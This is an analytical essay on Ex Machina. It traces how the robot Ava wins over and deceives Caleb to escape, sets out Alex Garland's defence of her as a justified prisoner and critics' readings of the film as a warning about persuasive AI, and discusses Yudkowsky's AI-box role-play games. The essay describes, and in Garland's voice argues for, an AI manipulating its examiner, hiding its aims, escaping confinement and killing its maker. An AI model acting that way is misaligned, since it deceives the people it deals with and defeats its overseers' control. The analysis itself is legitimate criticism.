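# Alex Garland on Ava's manipulation of Caleb in Ex Machina

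## How Ava wins over Caleb in the film

*Ex Machina* is a 2014 British science fiction film about a robot, Ava, who escapes her maker's house by winning over Caleb, the young man he has brought in to assess her. Alex Garland wrote it, and it was his first credit as a director. Garland sides with Ava and regards her deception as a fair way for a prisoner to escape, while many viewers still take the film as a warning about machines that can talk people into things. Both readings depend on what the characters tell each other over a few days, and in what order.

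Caleb Smith (Domhnall Gleeson), a 26-year-old programmer at Blue Book, the world's most popular search engine, believes he has won a staff lottery. The prize is a week with the company's founder, Nathan Bateman (Oscar Isaac), in an isolated house that turns out to be a research facility. Nathan lives there with Kyoko (Sonoya Mizuno), a servant who never speaks. After Caleb signs a non-disclosure agreement, Nathan says he has built an artificial intelligence and wants Caleb to test it. The AI, Ava (Alicia Vikander), has a woman's face and a plainly mechanical body, and lives behind glass. Caleb meets her in sessions that the film numbers from one to seven, and discusses her with Nathan in between.

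### The test Caleb thinks he is giving

Nathan first describes the job as a Turing test. Alan Turing proposed this game to replace the vague question of whether machines can think. As *React to This (RTT)* (2025), a paper on nonverbal versions of the test, describes it, a human interrogator questions a human and a machine, and the machine succeeds if it convinces the interrogator that it is the human. The interrogator cannot see either one. Turing was asking about thinking, as *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) points out, but people often mistake his game for a test of consciousness, that is, of whether there is something it is like to be the machine.

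After the first session, Caleb objects that the examiner in a Turing test should not be able to see the machine. Nathan answers that they are well past that, and that Caleb would take Ava for a human if he only heard her voice. Nathan wants to know whether Caleb will still feel that she is conscious when he can see that she is a robot. Garland said in Scientific American's *The Inner Lives of Robots* that he wrote these lines to explain that Ava's test comes after the Turing test, because someone who checked his script had pointed out that a Turing test needs blind controls. Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics who advised on the film, considers Ava's test "much better than the Turing Test", The Escapist reported. Shanahan has since named it the Garland test, and according to *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* current AI systems already pass it with a significant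 proportion of their users.

The test's weakness is that it relies on the judge's impression, and a judge may feel that a machine is conscious and be wrong. Caleb sees the difficulty on the second day, when he compares his conversations with Ava to testing a chess computer by only playing chess. He could learn from the games whether the computer makes good moves, but not whether it knows what chess is. Garland made much the same point to Emblidge in *Alex Garland Wants You To Stop Calling Him an Auteur*, saying that a sophisticated language program could pass the Turing test without being sentient, while a dog, which is sentient, could not get close.

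Nathan impatiently tells Caleb to lay off the textbook approach. The evening before, he had asked Caleb how he felt about Ava and wanted "nothing analytical" in the answer. So from the first day Nathan steers Caleb away from analysis and towards his feelings, which Ava exploits.

### Six sessions

Ava's first approaches to Caleb are modest. In the first session, according to the transcript in Scraps from the Loft's *Ex Machina (2014)*, she tells him that she has never met anyone new, only Nathan, and asks whether he will come back the next day. In the second, she asks if he wants to be her friend, then complains that their conversations are one-sided because he studies her answers while she learns nothing about him. He agrees to talk about himself, and within minutes she knows that he is single, that he has no brothers or sisters, and that his parents died in a car crash when he was fifteen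 and sitting in the back seat. She also jokingly repeats a line he had used on her moments earlier, about being interested to see what she would choose. Caleb later tells Nathan that the joke is the best indication of AI he has seen in her.

Then Ava asks Caleb whether Nathan is his friend, and whether he is a good friend. Caleb hedges, and the power fails. The house has been having outages that lock the doors and knock out Nathan's cameras and microphones. During this one, Ava tells Caleb that Nathan is not his friend and that he should not trust anything Nathan says. When the power returns, she is chatting about books. At dinner Nathan asks what she did during the outage, and Caleb says that nothing happened. It is a small lie, but Caleb now shares a secret with Ava that he is keeping from Nathan, and he has known each of them for two days.

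In the third session, Ava turns to attraction. She tells Caleb that she has never left her room and would like to see a busy traffic intersection, perhaps with him. Caleb jokes that it's a date. She asks him to close his eyes and dresses for it. *Ex Machina (2014)*, Dirks's day-by-day synopsis, describes her outfit as a black wig, a flowery dress, a sweater and light stockings. She asks if he is attracted to her and tells him that his "micro expressions" have given him away. She says that at night she hopes he is watching her on the cameras.

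In the fourth session, Caleb admits to Ava that he is there to find out whether she is conscious or only simulating it, and she replies that this makes her sad. During the next power outage, he asks whether Nathan stages the outages to spy on them. Ava confesses that she causes them herself, by reversing the power flow through the plates that charge her batteries. Caleb doesn't tell Nathan.

By the fifth session, Ava is questioning Caleb. She warns him that she will know if he lies, catches him lying about his favorite color and his earliest memory, and asks whether he is a good person. She then asks what will happen to her if she fails his test, whether anyone tests him and might switch him off, and why anyone should do that to her. The Strange Horizons review notes that the balance of power shifts toward Ava with each session, and that Caleb never gets a guarantee of her honesty, though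 she can hold him to his. During the power outage that follows, she tells him that she wants to be with him.

Caleb's sympathy for Ava turns into a plan when Nathan mentions that he will build the next model by keeping her body and erasing her memories. Caleb refills Nathan's glass until Nathan passes out, then takes his keycard and searches his computer. He finds footage of earlier robots in captivity, including one who scratched at a glass wall until her hands broke off, and then finds their bodies in Nathan's bedroom cabinets. Kyoko peels back her skin to show him that she is a robot too. Caleb is so shaken that he cuts open his forearm to make sure he is not one.

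In the sixth session, Caleb waits for the outage and tells Ava that Nathan is going to reprogram her, which he calls the same as killing her. She begs for his help. He says he will get Nathan drunk that night, take his keycard and reprogram the security system so that the two of them can leave and lock Nathan inside. Ava's only task is to cut the power at ten.

### Nathan's hidden test

On Caleb's last evening, Nathan turns down the drink and wants Caleb's verdict on Ava. Caleb says that her AI is beyond doubt. Nathan suggests that Ava can like people but may be only pretending to like Caleb so that she can escape, which Caleb has not considered. Nathan then plays back a recording of Caleb and Ava's plan. Two days earlier, Caleb had watched on a silent monitor as Nathan tore up one of Ava's drawings. Nathan used the scene as cover to place a battery-powered camera in her room, so he could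 still watch her during the outages.

Nathan explains that the real test was whether Ava could use Caleb to escape. He had put her in a maze with Caleb as the only way out, and to take it she would have to use "self-awareness, imagination, manipulation, sexuality, empathy". Nathan had chosen Caleb based on his search history, which showed a young man with a moral compass, no family and no girlfriend. When Caleb asks whether Nathan designed Ava's face from Caleb's pornography searches, Nathan does not deny it.

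Nathan and Ava have both been manipulating Caleb all week, working on his feelings and false beliefs instead of giving him honest reasons. Nathan invented the lottery. When Caleb saw through it, Nathan flattered him with a second story, that he had picked Caleb as the most talented coder in the company. On the third day, Caleb asked whether Nathan had programmed Ava to flirt with him. Nathan assured him that she was not pretending to like him, but on the last day he suggests that she was. Nathan's cruelty was also partly for show. He says he tore up the drawing knowing that Ava could present this to Caleb as proof of Nathan's brutality and her love.

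In Gizmodo's *Director Alex Garland Explains Why Ex Machina Is So Disturbingly Sexy*, Garland confirms that Nathan is deliberately "presenting himself as something from which this machine needs to be rescued", a bullying, predatory, violent man. Garland leaves open whether Nathan invents this character or exaggerates his own. The bodies in the cabinets are evidence against pure invention, since Caleb found them with a stolen card and the footage showed robots Nathan had built before Ava. Either way, Caleb accepts the role of rescuer. The New Statesman describes him as casting himself as a knight in shining armour, and adds that it occurs to neither man that Ava might have an interior life they cannot access.

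Nathan declares the experiment a success. His words are "true AI", although plot summaries often have him say that Ava has proved she is conscious. Ava needed an excellent understanding of Caleb to win him over, but her success doesn't settle whether she has an inner life. That is the chess problem again, and Nathan himself had wondered a few minutes earlier whether they ever got past it. He had also helped her a great deal by finding a lonely, kind-hearted examiner and then playing the villain for him.

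The power goes out at ten. Nathan says the plan might have worked, and Caleb tells him that it has. Caleb had suspected that Nathan was listening, so the night before, while Nathan was unconscious, he changed the system to open the doors in an outage instead of locking them. He had let Ava, too, believe that he had yet to do this. Nathan knocks Caleb out and goes after Ava with a metal bar, breaking off her forearm. Kyoko stabs Nathan in the back, and he strikes her down. Ava then takes the knife and kills him.

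Caleb regains consciousness and finds Ava standing over him. "Will you stay here?" she asks, and gives no reason. He watches through glass as she repairs herself with an arm and skin from the earlier robots and puts on a white dress. She leaves with Nathan's keycard, and the door locks behind her, trapping Caleb, who shouts her name. She takes the helicopter that was due to fly him home, then goes to a city and stands at a busy intersection.

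Most of what Ava told Caleb was true. Nathan did lie to him, she did cause the outages, and she was right to fear what would happen after the test. Her question about why anyone should be able to switch her off gave him a good, honest reason to help her, but she asked it only after the offer of friendship, the shared secret and the date. She also let him believe, without having to say so, that they would leave together. If she had already decided otherwise, that was her central deception.

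### How the film misleads its audience

Garland says he built the film to do to viewers roughly what Ava does to Caleb. In JoBlo's *Exclusive 1:1 Interview* (2015), he says there is "no trick" when she first appears, because her mesh and transparent limbs leave no doubt that she is a machine. He told NPR that he then wanted to "gradually remove your sense of Ava being a machine" while she still looks like one. The mesh helps because it catches the light like a spider's web and sometimes brings out the shape of a woman's torso. The sound also helps, with a pulse that resembles a heartbeat and a slightly nursery-like quality meant to suggest innocence.

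Attraction also helps Ava win Caleb over. Garland told Gizmodo that the audience and Caleb have the same task, to work out what is going on inside Ava's head, and that he put obstacles in the way. The main ones are her apparent gender and her sexuality. A viewer who is wondering whether Ava likes Caleb, or whether Caleb should like Ava, has stopped asking what she is thinking. Garland doesn't hide this either. On the third day, Caleb asks Nathan whether he gave Ava sexuality as a diversion, like a stage magician with a hot assistant. Nathan talks him out of the suspicion, and viewers can easily drop it too.

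Viewers easily take Caleb for the protagonist, partly because they arrive at the house with him and learn most things when he does. Garland calls him a "seeming protagonist", and told Robinson (2015), in *Alex Garland is fine with not having answers for Ex Machina's questions*, that the character who appears to fill that role doesn't. Garland also planted a false lead. He told JoBlo that he expected anyone who had seen *Blade Runner* to suspect that Caleb was the real machine, and he encouraged them with odd symmetrical scars on Caleb's back and a car crash that might be an implanted memory. Viewers who think they have spotted the twist stop looking for one, which helps hide that Ava is the protagonist.

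Garland told Tangcay (2015), in *Alex Garland talks Ex Machina*, that Ava is "subtly often driving the scene". She asks most of the questions in the second and fifth sessions, which are supposedly examinations of her.

### Whether Ava feels anything for Caleb

The film does not settle whether Ava ever loved Caleb, and Garland and Vikander, who played Ava, disagreed about it. Garland told JoBlo that she did not, and that she was in a prison and saw a means to get out. While playing the part, Vikander imagined that Ava was connecting with Caleb until he gave a wrong answer, and from then on felt she could rely only on herself. Garland called this a beautiful argument and was happy to let it stand beside his own.

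Garland recalled Caleb giving the wrong answer in the third session, when Ava asks what will happen if she is switched off and Caleb hesitates even though he knows. The exchange is actually in the fifth session, and the dialogue fits Garland's account poorly. Caleb says he doesn't know, and this seems true, since he learns about the next model from Nathan only afterwards. Ava has just called out two trivial lies, but she does not challenge this answer. Vikander's reading is still possible, but Ava would have to be put off by Caleb's helplessness, or his doubt about whose side he is on, more than by any dishonesty.

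The film offers little other evidence of Ava's feelings, because she is rarely on screen without a man to persuade. In one late scene she asks Nathan whether it is strange to have made something that hates him, while Caleb can see them but not hear them. If she means it, she has feelings about at least one person. The only evidence of her feelings about Caleb is how she leaves him, and even careful viewers describe that differently. Dirks writes that she glances briefly towards Caleb as the elevator door closes. In the synopsis published by Scraps from the Loft, she ignores his pleas and looks last at the bodies of Nathan and Kyoko.

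## Garland's case that Ava is the hero

Garland's defence of Ava starts from the fact that she is locked up, and doesn't depend on her having loved Caleb or been honest with him. When Tangcay suggested in December 2015 that Ava was to some extent the villain, Garland replied that for him "Ava's the hero". He said that from her side she does nothing bad: "She's a prisoner and she's trying to escape which is fair enough." The other characters give her reason not to trust them fully, so she feels she has to get out by herself.

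Garland had made the same case to journalists in Toronto while promoting the film. "I'm with Ava," he says in Scene Creek's *Alex Garland Talks Allegiances and A.I. in Ex Machina*, and he describes the story from inside her glass box. Her jailer is "predatory and frightening and intimidating", and then a friend of his arrives whom she may not be able to trust. Garland doesn't name this friend, who is Caleb. Viewers know Caleb as a kind and rather lonely young man, but Ava meets a stranger who works for Nathan and whose verdict may decide whether she survives. The description fits the first few days better than the last, because Caleb has offered to free her by then.

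### A prison film

At a roundtable during the film's limited release in 2015, a journalist compared Ava to a femme fatale, the seductress of film noir who leads a man to his ruin. Garland said he didn't see the film as noir at all. "I see it as a prison break movie," he told Emblidge and the others. Ava knows there is a world outside and that things could end badly for her if she fails, and she may know that other machines came before her.

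The choice of genre matters because lying counts against a femme fatale but hardly against a prisoner. In SlashFilm's *Alex Garland 'Ex Machina' Interview*, also from 2015, Garland says that from the beginning the robot was secretly the protagonist and the film was about "somebody who should not be imprisoned getting out". He mentions *The Shawshank Redemption*, and few viewers of that film think worse of its hero for deceiving a prison warden for years while he digs a tunnel.

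Nathan has little reason to complain that Ava escaped, since he had set escape as the test. In SlashFilm's *Alex Garland And Oscar Isaac Explain And Dissect The Ending*, Garland says that Nathan meant to keep building robots until one outsmarted him, and that being outsmarted means not noticing it happen.

Garland nearly always adds that other people may see Ava differently. He told Tangcay that the verdict depends on "whose perspective you choose to see the story from", and that nobody in the film is purely good or evil. He learned this from the response to his first novel, *The Beach*, which he meant as a criticism of young Western backpackers in Southeast Asia but which some readers took as a celebration of them. He also admits his own bias, saying he was "on Ava's side from the get-go", before she even appears in the script, and became very attached to her. Because he distrusted himself,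 he sent the script to a geneticist, a feminist and an AI researcher to check.

Garland's case depends only partly on perspective, though. If Ava should not be in prison, that is as true from Caleb's point of view as from hers. A viewer who identifies with Caleb can grant that she had every right to leave and still object to how she did it. And if Ava has no inner life, there is nobody in the glass box for a viewer to side with. Garland's defence therefore depends on Ava being conscious, which the film's own test doesn't establish. He wasn't entirely consistent about this in 2015. In Toronto he called her sentient, but that April he told Robinson that he preferred to leave open whether she has an emotional life or only fakes one.

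### What a conscious machine is owed

If a machine is conscious, Garland has no doubts about its rights. In *Alex Garland on Artificial Intelligence*, an interview for Film4, which helped fund the film, Bray asks whether a machine as sentient as a human should have the same rights. Garland answers that a machine with our kind of consciousness would not differ meaningfully from a child. He says people could not deny it rights because of differences in intelligence, since then "stupid people would have fewer rights than smart people". He adds that people already bring new consciousnesses into the world when they have children, and that he can't see why housing one in a machine should be so much more alarming.

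This is a good argument against the view that a conscious machine matters less because of what it is made of, but it doesn't help decide whether a given machine is conscious. Bray accepts the argument and is also lenient about the deception, describing Ava as using "a technical untruth to realise a laudable larger goal". That description is mild, given that Ava flirts with Caleb for a week and then locks him in.

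### HAL and President Ava

Garland was more definite about Ava five years later. In March 2020, in episode *#77* of his podcast on artificial intelligence, Lex Fridman compared her with HAL 9000, the computer in Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* that kills all but one of its spaceship's crew. He asked whether each was good or evil. According to the transcript in AI Podcast Clips' *Ava's Smile*, Garland answered, "Ava's good, in my opinion." He said HAL is neutral, because Kubrick doesn't present HAL as having a sophisticated emotional life. HAL has a mission to complete, and Garland called this "a version of the paperclip". He meant a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make paperclips destroys humanity without malice, because people are in the way.

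So Garland judges HAL and Ava by their inner lives and motives, not by the harm they do. That standard requires reading the inner life correctly, which he admits is hard even with HAL. When an astronaut is shutting HAL down, HAL says he is afraid. Garland points out that HAL may feel fear, or may just have worked out that this is a sensible thing to say to someone he wants to stop. Both explanations would also fit Ava when she begs Caleb for help. Garland believes she is different, partly because of a smile late in the film, and he told Fridman that she is "a conscious being with a consciousness different from mine". He acknowledged that many viewers had instead seen an evil robot who murders two men and escapes.

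Fridman then asked what kind of world Ava would create if she were President of the United States. In Garland's example, someone stabs a friend of yours in a mugging, and you learn that the attacker is fifteen, that both his parents were addicted to crystal meth and that he had been an addict himself since he was ten. Garland said you would feel differently about the stabbing, but you would also be wary of making the boy president. He thought nothing in Ava's nature inclined her towards badness, but her first experience of the world was of humans keeping her prisoner. "So I'm not sure she'd be a great president," he said. He joked that he would vote for her over Boris Johnson, the British prime minister at the time.

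This concession matters because the upbringing that makes the boy less guilty also makes him less safe. Garland can hold that Ava did nothing wrong in the house and still hesitate to give her power outside it. He did not blame robots in general for this, since a sentient robot with a kinder start might make a fine president. He made a similar argument about people in Film Stories' *28 Years Later interview* (2025), while discussing the psychology of war crimes: "if you create a reasonable environment, you will get reasonable people." By that reasoning, Nathan bears much of the blame for how Ava turned out.

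### "In defense of artificial intelligence"

Garland's sympathy for Ava goes along with a hopeful view of AI in general. In April 2015 he told NPR that he had made the film "in defense of artificial intelligence" and that its anxiety is about the humans. In the South China Morning Post's *Alex Garland's Ex Machina is a man-vs-machine tale*, he says that science fiction stories as a whole "tell you more about people than they do about machines". When Robinson objected that he had ultimately made a horror film and asked where the hope was, he answered that "the horror is with people". His hope is that AIs might be more reasonable than we are.

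Garland told Robinson that people mostly don't know why they think and feel as they do, and that they deceive themselves all day long. He imagined Ava as having no motives hidden from herself. If you stopped her and asked why she was angry or scared, she could tell you, and he thought this might make her better than us. But she could know her reasons without being willing to share them, and in the film she keeps the important ones from Caleb.

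Garland also hopes that AIs will outlast us. He expects humans to die out on this planet, or at least in this solar system. He told Bray that a voyage to another world would take about 600,000 years, by which time any surviving travellers would have evolved into a different species. AIs might make the journey instead. He regards them as a continuation of humanity, like children, and he says that what we want from our children "almost more than anything is that they outlive us". *Ex Machina’s Director on why A.I. is humanity’s last hope* (Siegel, 2015) quotes him telling *Wired* that the survival of AIs on our behalf is "not problematic, it's desirable".

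The comparison with children, though appealing, assumes that humans and AI will live together peacefully for a long time, as parents hope to do with the children who outlive them. People who fear AI doubt that this will happen. Ava's stabbing of Nathan is an example of what they fear, since she is the nearest thing he has to a child.

### What he grants to the fears

In 2015, when the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk were warning that AI could be very dangerous, Garland told Gizmodo that this was "potentially true" and "potentially reasonable". But he said that nuclear power could be very dangerous too, and people use it anyway. He also thought that humans tend to do whatever becomes possible, so it is more useful to ask how to deal with strong AI when it arrives than whether to build it.

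He takes the comparison further in Engadget's *'Ex Machina' director embraces the rise of superintelligent AI* (1 April 2015). He says there are "legitimate reasons to be scared of superintelligence", just as there are reasons to be scared of nuclear power, which is why the film keeps alluding to Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who led the building of the atomic bomb. Garland describes himself as fairly green but still in favour of nuclear power. He can easily picture the danger of a superintelligence controlling drones and deciding which humans to kill, but he says a human mind is also extremely dangerous if you give it the life and powers of Stalin or Pol Pot. He sees this as a case for "checks and balances, rather than an argument against AIs".

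This reply has a gap, because Garland's reassurance is about the kind of AI he considers less likely. He says he finds nothing necessarily frightening about an AI with a consciousness similar to ours. But in the same interview he says that real AIs probably won't see the world as we do, and that *Ex Machina* may not help by encouraging people to think they will. HAL, whom he compares to the paperclip machine, would be the better example of the other kind, and Garland's answer to that kind is the checks and balances.

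Garland argued in 2015 that much of the public anxiety about AI has nothing to do with AI. He told Gizmodo that no big breakthrough explained why so many films about it were coming out at once. He attributed them to unease about technology companies, because our phones and laptops hold a great deal of information about us and we don't understand how they work. Nathan, who calls Caleb "dude" and "bro", is partly a parody of the way such companies pretend to be our friends while they take our money and data.

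Garland was still blaming the companies in 2025, after breakthroughs in AI. That spring, in BroBible's *We Asked ‘Ex Machina’ Director Alex Garland About ChatGPT’s New Ability*, he discussed a chatbot that could now imitate the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. He compared the arrival of AI in the arts to the tide coming in. "To me, the problem is not actually AI itself," he said. He was concerned about the people who run the companies, who in his view have more power than politicians, answer to nobody and in some cases think of themselves as messiahs. In June he told Film Stories that he had "an intense dislike of tech companies and their leaders". His BroBible remarks were about art, so we can't infer from them what he thinks of chatbots that can persuade people.

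### Critics who side with Ava

Oscar Isaac, who plays Nathan, agrees with Garland that Ava is not a villain. When SlashFilm's interviewer pointed out in April 2015 that she kills Nathan and leaves Caleb behind, Isaac said she does it "for survival", because otherwise "she's going to be killed". He was less sure what she would do next, and wondered whether she would come to see all of humanity as a hindrance.

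Several critics have reached a similar verdict by considering what the two men want from her. In *Feminus Ex Machina*, an essay for the *Los Angeles Review of Books*, Velmet and Jonsson (2015) place Ava in a long line of artificial women. They argue that older films gave male machines such as HAL a superhuman intellect and female ones a beautiful body, like the docile robot housewives of *The Stepford Wives*. Ava at first seems to belong with the second group. The film's sympathies gradually shift to her, they argue, because "her personhood is being ignored", not because she is likeable or even empathetic. Their case is stronger than Garland's in one respect, because a viewer can accept it without sharing his affection for her.

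They are harder on Caleb than most viewers are. They write that he never questions his role as Ava's examiner, hardly asks her anything, and mostly talks about himself. They see his affection as an offer made "from a position of power", which she turns down. This is a little unfair, since he talks about himself largely because Ava asks him to. But they are right that he has the keycard and she doesn't, and that his plan to rescue her is also a plan to leave with her. InBetweenDrafts (2025) similarly describes Ava behind the glass as a reflection of Caleb's desire "to be needed, to be noble, to be chosen".

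Helen Lewis wrote the profile of Garland in the New Statesman in early 2015, after a friend asked her to watch the film and tell him how it looked from a feminist perspective. She saw it as a critique of male fantasies of power. Nathan imagines himself as a god, and he makes his AI female because he presumes she will serve him. Lewis supports this reading with a remark by Deborah Cameron, a professor of linguistics at Oxford, about the female voices of lifts and satnavs. Cameron told her that people say they want an "approachable" voice when they mean a subservient one.

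### Whether the film objectifies Ava

Lewis also objected to Garland in person that the film has to objectify Ava to criticise the way men objectify her. The camera lingers on Ava as she looks at her naked body in a mirror, and the film shows several other naked women but no men without trousers.

Garland replied that he had ignored all the advice to add naked men for balance because he wanted to expose the inequality, and adding them would have undermined that point. He gave a similar defence of Ava's gender at the roundtable with Emblidge, saying that reversing the sexes would have been untrue to the world and would have produced "a very, very misogynistic film". He didn't explain why, but presumably he was thinking of the ending, in which a male robot would kill one woman and leave another locked up. He told Robinson that he meant the nudity in general to be confrontational, an "attack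 on the viewer" who has got used to the film's calm surfaces.

That explanation works well for the dead robots in Nathan's cabinets, which are plainly not titillating. The geneticist Adam Rutherford, who advised on the film, also defended the rest of it to Lewis. He acknowledged her worry about the male gaze but saw no likeness to Michael Bay's *Transformers* films, in which he said the camera treats the actress Megan Fox much as "a horny 14-year-old" would.

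The mirror scene is harder to defend on Garland's own terms. His reply to Lewis explains why the men stay dressed, but not why Ava has to be naked for so long. Earlier in the film, the camera looks at her as Caleb does because Garland wants the audience to be as distracted as Caleb is. By the time she stands at the mirror, Nathan is dead and the trick is over, so that reason no longer applies. If Garland sides with the machine, the camera might have done the same here, but it is still looking at her body, as Caleb is through the glass. Velmet and Jonsson instead see Ava putting on the skin as her "triumphant coming into her own". Garland told Lewis that it isn't up to him to decide whether the film is misogynistic.

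## The film as a warning about persuasive AI

A viewer can agree with Garland that Ava had every right to leave and still be alarmed by how she escaped. Her power cuts freed her only because Caleb had reprogrammed the doors.

Persuasive AI means a system that can change what people believe or do by talking to them. Those doors are the basis for reading the film as a warning about such systems. Somebody can usually let a machine out, however well it is confined, and a capable enough machine will look for that person, study him and use him. The argument doesn't require Ava to be wicked, or even conscious, because Caleb ends up trapped either way. Metavert's *Ex Machina* describes a viewer who can't tell whether she is a person who deserved to go free or "an optimization process that identified manipulation as the shortest path" out.

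### Who takes it as a warning

The technology writer Azeem Azhar read the film as a pessimistic story in line with Nick Bostrom's warnings that people will struggle to control an AI that can strategise, or to know what it would do once free. He thought it only seemed to be about a robot who wants to be human. The ending fits his reading, since the film stops just as Ava reaches the city, without showing what she does next. In December 2015 the Washington Post published Joel Achenbach's article "'Ex Machina' and the paper clips of doom". The headline refers to Bostrom's paperclip machine, a comparison Garland himself reserves for HAL.

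Other critics are more troubled by how likeable Ava is. Buffalo Vibe's reviewer writes that fantasy gives us hulking monsters, while the real danger is "a being so sympathetic that we let our guard down". In *The Saturday Rumpus Review of Ex Machina* (2015), the critic had expected Ava at least to look towards Caleb before abandoning him, and concludes that she no longer has any reason to pretend. He adds that viewers should have expected this, because Nathan had asked minutes earlier whether she was using Caleb to escape.

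The comparison with chatbots came later. A writer for Inverse, marking the film's tenth anniversary, says that today's chatbots probably won't murder anyone but that "there are people out there right now making Caleb's mistake". The mistake is to treat a machine's impressive conversation as proof of a mind. Cathrine Knudsen's essay *Arbeiderne som forsvant*, published in the Norwegian film magazine Montages in October 2026, has a summary line that translates as "Don't let on that you are a security hole". Knudsen is struck by how easily people get hooked on machines that play on their need to be understood and have their feelings returned. She writes that people feed these machines their emotions, and that the machines learn from them how to manipulate people. She is surer than Garland that the machines have no mind, since she thinks we want to believe in something that cannot be there.

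### Charles Rubin on the people who build such machines

The political scientist Charles T. Rubin gives the fullest version of the warning in *Mind Games* (The New Atlantis, 2017), and he directs it more at Nathan than at Ava. He begins with Ava's test. Nathan thinks she could already pass Turing's version, and Rubin finds it hard to see why Nathan would invent a new one and then cheat on it by showing Caleb a body designed to appeal to him.

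His answer lies in Nathan's hidden test. Nathan gave Ava the ability to manipulate people and a wish to be free, and counted her use of both as success. Rubin asks whether she would have seemed any less human if she had been grateful to Caleb, even without wanting to be with him, or if she had calmly accepted her fate. Neither would have counted as success in Nathan's test, so Rubin thinks the deception partly reflects what Nathan was looking for. On this view, Ava's behaviour is good evidence of what happens when a developer rewards deception, but weak evidence that intelligent machines in general will deceive people.

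Rubin accepts that few developers share Nathan's indifference to the end of humanity. But he thinks that profit, efficiency and other ordinary motives will still decide which human behaviours they copy, and that they may be as slow as Nathan to notice the risks. His main worry is about robots sold as companions and carers. People who badly need company may accept a partial version of a human being, and he points out that the harm to them need not resemble what happens to Caleb. A machine that never disappoints its user may do even more damage than one that eventually does, if the user stops wanting anything richer. Rubin asks whether we should have been happy for Caleb if he and Ava had left together.

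He also notices how little persuasion Caleb needs to believe that Kyoko is human. She never speaks, and Caleb takes her for a human servant because of her body language and Nathan's claim that she knows no English. Caleb imagines most of her humanity himself, which suggests that the danger does not lie wholly in brilliant conversation.

Not everyone thought the film was a useful warning. Channel 4's *Ex Machina* (March 2015) called it a "dangerous diversion in the AI debate" that showed how limited our ideas of AI are. A review in The Conversation complained that the film gives up intelligent argument for drama, which makes the danger fairly predictable. This is a fair criticism of the last act, because a creature killing its maker is an old story and the stabbing doesn't show how an AI might persuade people. It applies less to the six earlier sessions, when Ava is shut in a room and has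 to get everything she wants through Caleb.

### The AI-box experiment

Well before Ex Machina came out in 2014, people were arguing about whether a confined AI could talk its way out. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, kept meeting people who wanted to keep a powerful AI in an "AI box" until its programmers were convinced it was safe. The box would be sealed hardware, and the AI could affect the world only by communicating with the programmers. Yudkowsky thought an AI much more intelligent than a human would persuade somebody to let it out, but people usually replied that a person can always say no.

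In 2002 Yudkowsky offered to test that reply with a role-play in which he would play the boxed AI and the doubter would play the gatekeeper, who can release the AI but is meant to refuse. They would talk in a private text chat for at least two hours, and Yudkowsky would pay the gatekeeper $10 if the AI was still in the box at the end. The gatekeeper could decide in advance to believe anything, as firmly as he liked. Yudkowsky played against Nathan Russell in March and David McFadzean in July, with $20 at stake the second time, and both let him out.

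The players in those games had agreed only on secrecy and the minimum time. Afterwards Yudkowsky wrote a fuller set of rules, and says he had already kept to the ones for the AI's side:

- The AI player can say anything within the game, true or false, but can't offer the other person real money or favours.
- The gatekeeper has to release the AI knowingly and voluntarily, so tricking him into typing the words doesn't count.
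- The gatekeeper must keep talking until the time is up, but he can resist however he likes, including by dropping out of character or refusing to be convinced for no reason at all.
- He has the sole power to release the AI and also the right to do so, and he can't consult friends or a committee.
- Neither player ever reveals anything but the result, unless both agree.

Retellings tend to make the story more dramatic. The Spectator's *Why we must pull the plug on superintelligence* gives the AI "only two hours to win its freedom", but two hours was the minimum length of a game. Retellings also tend to end in 2002. Yudkowsky's *Shut up and do the impossible!* (2008) describes three later games, which he played after people began offering him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. He thought they were more curious than sincerely convinced that no AI could do it, but the money tempted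 him. He checked that they could afford to lose it, won the first game and lost the next two. Then he stopped because he didn't like the person he became when he started to lose.

So the gatekeeper released the AI in three of the five known games. If the players reported honestly, this disproves the claim that nobody resolved to refuse could be talked out of it by text. It also supports Yudkowsky's larger argument to some extent, since a superhuman AI should be better at this than he is. But the games can't show how often a gatekeeper would give in, because Yudkowsky played the AI every time, against volunteers. He calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

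The stakes were also higher in the later games. Russell and McFadzean gave up $10 and $20 by releasing him, while the three later gatekeepers stood to lose thousands, and two of them held out. Perhaps people are harder to persuade when giving in is expensive, but the later players also held different beliefs, and five games are too few to separate the two explanations. None of the gatekeepers thought they were talking to a real AI. A gatekeeper who believed that opening the box could kill people might be much more stubborn.

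Yudkowsky kept the transcripts secret because he expected that anyone who read a winning argument would decide it wouldn't have worked on them. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding out why the gatekeepers gave in, and whether the same thing would persuade a guard outside a game. Hal Finney, one of his readers, suggested letting other people question the gatekeeper in public beforehand to show how committed he was. That would have made a release more impressive, but it wouldn't have helped explain why the gatekeeper gave in.

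### Is Caleb a gatekeeper?

Knowledge (XXG)'s *AI capability control*, a copy of an older Wikipedia article, describes Nathan's building in *Ex Machina* as a physical AI box. In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, an interview published by Horgan, a journalist asks Yudkowsky for his favourite AI film. He answers that AI in film is "universally awful" and that *Ex Machina* is as close to an exception as one could realistically ask for, but he doesn't give a reason or mention the box.

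The comparison doesn't fit Caleb. A gatekeeper starts the conversation knowing that his job is to refuse, whereas Caleb believes his job is to assess Ava, and "yes, she is conscious" is an acceptable answer. Nobody asks him to keep her in. By the time her release comes up, he has been on her side for days, and he proposes the plan himself.

Caleb also has no right to free Ava, whereas Yudkowsky's gatekeeper does have the right to free the AI. Yudkowsky mentions a case like Caleb's, a night janitor with a cellphone whom a real AI might win over if security were lax, but he sets it aside because he wants to test a different question. One of his ideas for future games is a gatekeeper who has the physical ability to free the AI but not the social right, which is close to Caleb's position.

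Nathan chose Caleb because he would probably be persuaded, whereas Yudkowsky originally played only against people who said they couldn't imagine any AI persuading them. Yudkowsky later relaxed that policy for money. He also had only typed words, while Ava has a face, a body and most of a week with Caleb.

The gatekeeper has only the AI working against him, while Caleb also has his employer, Nathan, who wants the escape attempt to happen and vouches for Ava's affection. Nathan does give him one general warning, that AIs will someday look back on humans as we look at fossil skeletons, but this is a prediction about humanity and doesn't make Caleb careful with Ava.

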